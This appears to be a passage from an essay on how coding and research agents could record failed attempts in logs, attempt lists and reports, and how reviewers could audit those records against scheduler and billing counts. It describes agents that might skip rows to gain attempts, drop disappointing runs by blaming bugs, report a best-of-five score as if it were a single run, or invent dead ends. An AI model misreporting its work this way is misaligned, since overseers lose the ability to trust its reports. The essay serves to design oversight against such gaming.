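The table gives crashed runs an error of zero, so anyone who sorts it by score without reading the status will find the crashes at the top. A blank would be safer. The script limited each search to about 200 experiments by counting rows that the agent wrote itself, so an agent could have got extra attempts by skipping rows. Nothing suggests that Shin's agents did this, but if the script counted runs of the scoring program instead, skipping rows would not give an agent more attempts.

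Discarded versions are also hard to check because outsiders cannot rerun most of them. The agent removed each one from its branch. Git still held the code in the original working folder, but the public archive contains the tables and the final code without the full Git store. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a similar loop for medical models, in which the agent also deletes the trained model from any run that scores worse.

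Trained models can be large enough to justify deleting them, but scripts and scores take up little space. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), the agent commits its script and measurements for every attempt, including aborted ones, to a branch it never deletes from. It overwrites the model files because rerunning an old script recreates them. If retraining would take days, a team could also keep each discarded model's answers on the test data, so that a reviewer could recalculate the score without the model.

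### Trees with dead ends

A table lists attempts in order but does not show which led to which. Liu and colleagues, whose packages of earlier failures had mixed effects on later agents, store attempts as a tree. Their format, the Agent-Native Research Artifact, has five types of entry: question, decision, experiment, dead end and pivot. A dead-end entry must include a hypothesis, a failure mode and a lesson.

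Their record of their own project includes the failed effort to make dead ends easier to find by cutting the code folders. In shortened form, the entry reads:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | With less routine code, accuracy on questions about failures will return to about 80% |
| Failure mode | Accuracy stayed at 57.5% |
| Lesson | Even about 200 lines of extra text can make failures hard to find |
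| Origin | Suggested by the AI |

This is a good entry in most respects. It separates the measurement from the conclusion, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can still use the 57.5 percent. The origin field shows whether an idea came from the researcher or the AI, and an AI suggestion keeps that label until the researcher confirms it. But unlike the experiments in the same tree, the entry has no pointer to the evidence. The format also has no field for anything the attempt left behind.

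*XScientist* (Luo, 2026; not the Luo who tested the AI auditor) describes a similar system. It stores experiments in a graph that includes bugs, repairs and discarded branches. A correction adds a new object linked to the old one instead of overwriting it. A validator checks that every link leads to an existing experiment, that the number of experiments matches the stated total, and that no experiment descends from itself. Like Liu and colleagues, Luo calls the exported files an Agent-Native Research Artifact, but their layout is different.

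The full record of a large tree of attempts can be too long to give to an agent. *DAGLoop* (2026), a system that designs and tests research methods, gives the agent a detailed history of the component it is working on and of those it builds on, but only summaries of the other branches. Each result stays attached to the version of the design that the agent tested, so if the design changes, the old result is kept but does not count against the new version.

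### The slow query as an attempt list

The shop's agent could have recorded its work on the orders page as follows. The numbers in the log row refer to entries in an invented log of 40 tool calls.

| Field | 1. Cache | 2. Index | 3. Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Avoid running the query on every visit | Find a customer's orders without scanning the whole table | Fetch less data |
| Change made | Kept a copy of each customer's order list in memory | Added an index on the customer column, on a test copy of the database | Fetched only the columns that the page displays |
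| Criterion set beforehand | Under 2 seconds, all tests pass | Under 2 seconds, all tests pass | Under 2 seconds, all tests pass; import no slower than 5 minutes (added after attempt 2) |
| Outcome | One test failed: the list was missing an order just placed | 0.2 seconds, all tests passed; import took 8 minutes instead of 5 | 0.5 seconds, all tests passed; import took 5 minutes |
| Reason for stopping | Failed test; did not try clearing the copy after each new order | Slower import; did not ask the owner whether this matters | Met all criteria; kept |
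| Log | Calls 7–15 | Calls 16–28 | Calls 29–39 |
| Effects left behind | None known; code deleted before any commit | Index dropped and migration file deleted; did not list the remaining indexes to confirm | New query in the final files |

Below the table, the agent could add: "Planned but not tried: moving old orders to an archive table."

The criterion row shows when the agent began to judge its work by import time, which a reviewer would otherwise have to infer from the log. The reasons for stopping show the next agent that a repaired cache is still worth trying. The last row gives a reviewer a reason to check the database for a forgotten index.

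Most owners would not want to read this table after every small job. They need the outcome and anything that might change their decision. The agent could keep its original report and add two sentences:

"I also tried a cache, but it failed a test because it missed new orders. An index cut the query to 0.2 seconds but slowed the nightly import from 5 minutes to 8, so I removed it. I can put it back if you prefer the faster page."

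### What belongs in the log, the list and the report

The table lists a proposed place to record each kind of information. Most existing rules cover human scientists or drug testing, so applying them to coding agents is also a proposal.

| Information | Where | Closest existing rule | Where the proposal goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tool call and output, including aborted runs | Log | The FDA expects drug manufacturers to save data from every injection, including aborted ones | Covers all of an agent's work |
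| Each attempt, with its outcome and reason for stopping | List | NIH's training slides ask for records of unsuccessful studies, and ICH wants all runs listed with reasons for failure | Covers software as well as research |
| The criterion | List | ICH wants criteria for rejecting a run in writing beforehand | Also records when the agent changed it |
| Pointer to the log, effects left behind | List | No direct counterpart in these rules | The whole item |
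| Discarded attempts that could change the reader's decision | Report | US misconduct rules can treat an omission as falsification if it makes the research record inaccurate | Includes attempts like the index, whose omission leaves the report accurate |
| Number of attempts behind a result | Report | NIH wants authors to say how often they repeated an experiment | Counts different analyses as well as repeats |

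The list also needs a rule for trivial errors, because dozens of entries for mistyped commands would make other attempts hard to find. Shin told the agent to fix simple bugs and rerun the experiment, and to record a crash only if the idea itself was broken. That works well for runs that produce no result. But any run with a result the agent could have reported should get an entry, even if the agent later blames a bug. Otherwise the agent could blame a bug for every disappointing score and leave it out.

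NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, asks authors in its 2026 checklist to disclose whether the full project needed more computing power than the reported experiments, for example because of "preliminary or failed experiments". NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before review, but it generally doesn't reject a paper for answering "no" to a question if the authors explain why.

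An author could satisfy this item by writing that the project used three times the reported computing power. Readers would learn that a lot of work is missing from the paper, but not how many attempts it involved or how they turned out. None of the checklist's 16 questions asks for the number of attempts or for an agent's logs. Luo and colleagues had recommended that conferences require these logs for AI-generated papers.

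Authors must also describe their use of language models if it is an important, original or non-standard part of their core methods. NeurIPS reviewing guidance applies the same idea to agents. An author could comply by naming the agent and explaining its role, without mentioning what it tried. For 2026, NeurIPS also lists "Negative Results" as a type of contribution, so authors can publish a failure that is interesting enough to fill a paper. Most dead ends aren't interesting enough for that and need only a line in a list.

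A research report can disclose many events briefly by grouping them by cause. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), in which agents reproduce and vary published finance studies, does this in an appendix. The researchers restarted a stage in 91 runs. In 59 of these, a usage limit, a crash or the end of a session had interrupted the work, so the restart had no obvious connection to the results. They also report their own mistakes, such as restarting a finished run by accident.

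In 35 runs, discarded outputs were moved to folders that no agent may read. This keeps the evidence for a reviewer without letting it influence later agents.

Full records carry legal risks. A log may contain passwords or customers' data, and a rival's lawyer might quote a careless remark in a patent dispute. These risks are a good reason to restrict access to the log and to write entries as plain facts, as the University of York and Indiana University advise for notebooks. They are a weaker reason to keep no list of attempts, since an entry such as "one test failed: the list was missing an order just placed" reveals very little. Some failed attempts are themselves confidential, because a competitor could save months by learning what didn't work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their format does not yet have detailed access control for the tree, so a team would have to remove such entries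 before sharing it, and could state how many it removed.

### Automatic capture or a list by the agent

An agent that writes its own list of attempts can explain why it stopped, but it can also leave some out. The study by Lee and colleagues showed that telling an agent to keep records is often not enough.

The labels that agents use can also depend on their instructions. In *Agora* (2026), 13 AI workers shared a record in Git and added 1,703 contributions in less than 12 days. Of the 1,124 contributions with a score, only 232 set a new best. The workers did not start using an explicit tag for negative results until after the first week, by which time the researchers had added new ways to view the record and changed some of the workers' prompts. A search for that tag would miss all the earlier failures, even though their scores were in the record.

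Software can capture attempts more reliably if the agent has to run its experiments through it. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system for research on training language models in which the agent requests an experiment and the surrounding software runs the job and the evaluation. The record links each request to its code, data, jobs and measurements. It would be hard for an agent in such a system to train a model without creating a record. But the software can't determine from a job why the agent requested it or stopped pursuing the idea.

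The tool that Liu and colleagues built for ongoing projects falls between these approaches. It is a set of instructions that an agent loads. At the end of each session, the agent reviews the conversation, tool outputs and code changes, and sorts what it finds into seven types. Decisions, experiments, dead ends and pivots go into the tree, while claims, practical tips and unclassified observations go elsewhere in the package. The agent can treat an observation as settled if, for example, the researcher has moved on and not returned to it for five turns. The researcher has no extra writing to do, but a language model decides what was important enough to record. If the model works from the agent's context, compaction may already have removed some attempts.

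A sensible compromise would divide the fields between the software and the agent. Whenever the agent runs a test or an evaluation, the software would open an entry with the time, the code version, the result and a pointer to the log. The agent would write the aim and the criterion before the run and the reason for stopping afterwards. It could group several runs into one attempt but could not delete any. If it left out the reason, a reviewer would at least see the blank and know where to look.

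### Comparing the list with outside counts

A record can be consistent and still be incomplete. Luo tested XScientist's checks on records of 20 real experiments, making six damaged copies of each. The damage included altered code, a changed score and a link to an experiment that did not exist. Together, the checks rejected all 120 damaged copies and accepted all 20 originals. Plain Git and a comparison of file fingerprints did equally well, but both needed an intact copy to compare against.

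None of the six kinds of damage was a missing attempt. If an agent never recorded an attempt, the validator would find no broken link, and the stated total would match. Luo acknowledges that the system cannot recover unrecorded events, and that someone who controls all the files could build a consistent false history.

Liu and colleagues tested an AI auditor in a similar way, planting five errors in each of 23 packages. It found 95 of the 115 errors, including all 23 claims that recommended an approach the tree listed as a dead end. It found only 5 of the 23 experiments that pointed to a nonexistent claim, because it worked through the claims and rarely checked the full list of experiments. This test did not include a deleted dead end either.

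To find missing attempts, a reviewer needs a count that the agent did not write. Suppose an agent builds 20 versions of an email-sorting program and reports that the best one is right 82.4 percent of the time. Its attempt list has 20 entries covering 46 training jobs. The list looks complete because the version history also contains 20 versions of the training script. The reviewer then asks for the computing bill and the records of the job scheduler, which assigns work to machines.

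| | Jobs | Machine hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and bill | 61 | 110 |
| Covered by the attempt list | 46 | 92 |
| **Difference** | **15** | **18** |
| Crashed within a minute and ran again | 9 | about 0 |
| A colleague's jobs on the same account | 2 | 2 |
| Unexplained | 4 | 16 |

Most of the difference is innocent, so the reviewer should ask about a mismatch before accusing anyone. Four jobs account for nearly all of the hours, so the reviewer can look at those first. Their outputs show that the agent trained the winning version four more times with different random starting values and got 79, 80, 80 and 81 percent. The reported 82.4 percent was therefore the best of five runs, which averaged 80.5 percent. The version history could not show the extra runs because the script had not changed.

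Real records can also disagree for harmless reasons. Liu and colleagues report 114 entries and 38 session logs for their own project's tree in one place, and 94 entries and 36 session records in another, probably because the record grew while they were writing.

Outside counts work best when each attempt uses a noticeable amount of computing. An agent that fits 300 statistical models in one session may generate a single job and a bill of a few cents, so the reviewer would need a count from the program that fits or scores the models. The shop's agent would leave no separate charge for the index, but the owner could have set the database to log every command that changes its structure, including those that created and dropped the index. None of these counts covers a machine the reviewer doesn't know about.

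Agents or people can also remove attempts from a list after the work is finished. To guard against this, the software could send a copy of the list, or just its fingerprint, to someone else after each session. A fingerprint would show that the list had changed, and a full copy would also show what was missing. Neither would reveal an attempt that the agent left out from the start.

### Invented dead ends

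If reviewers reward dead ends, agents may invent them. Liu and colleagues' instructions for converting existing papers into their format require a tree with at least one dead end, but also forbid the agent to make up results. If a paper mentions no failures, the agent can follow both instructions only by presenting something else, such as a rejected alternative, as a dead end.

Liu and colleagues are more cautious when they describe how reviewers would use the format. Reviewers would see from an automatic check whether the tree contains any dead ends, as a sign of honest documentation, but a tree without them would not fail. Authors who know that reviewers see this still have a reason to include a dead end.

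Checking each entry in the list against outside records also catches crudely fabricated entries. If an entry describes a six-hour training run and the scheduler has no such job, the reviewer should ask where the result came from. This is another reason for every entry to include a pointer to the log.

The comparison would not catch an agent that runs a hopeless experiment just to have a failure to report, because the job and the billed hours would be real. A reviewer who knows the subject might notice that nobody would have expected the attempt to work, but it is better not to give agents a reason to run it. Reviewers should check whether the entries match the log and the outside counts, and give no credit for the number of failures. If the shop's agent had rewritten the query first and stopped there, a list with one entry would have been complete.
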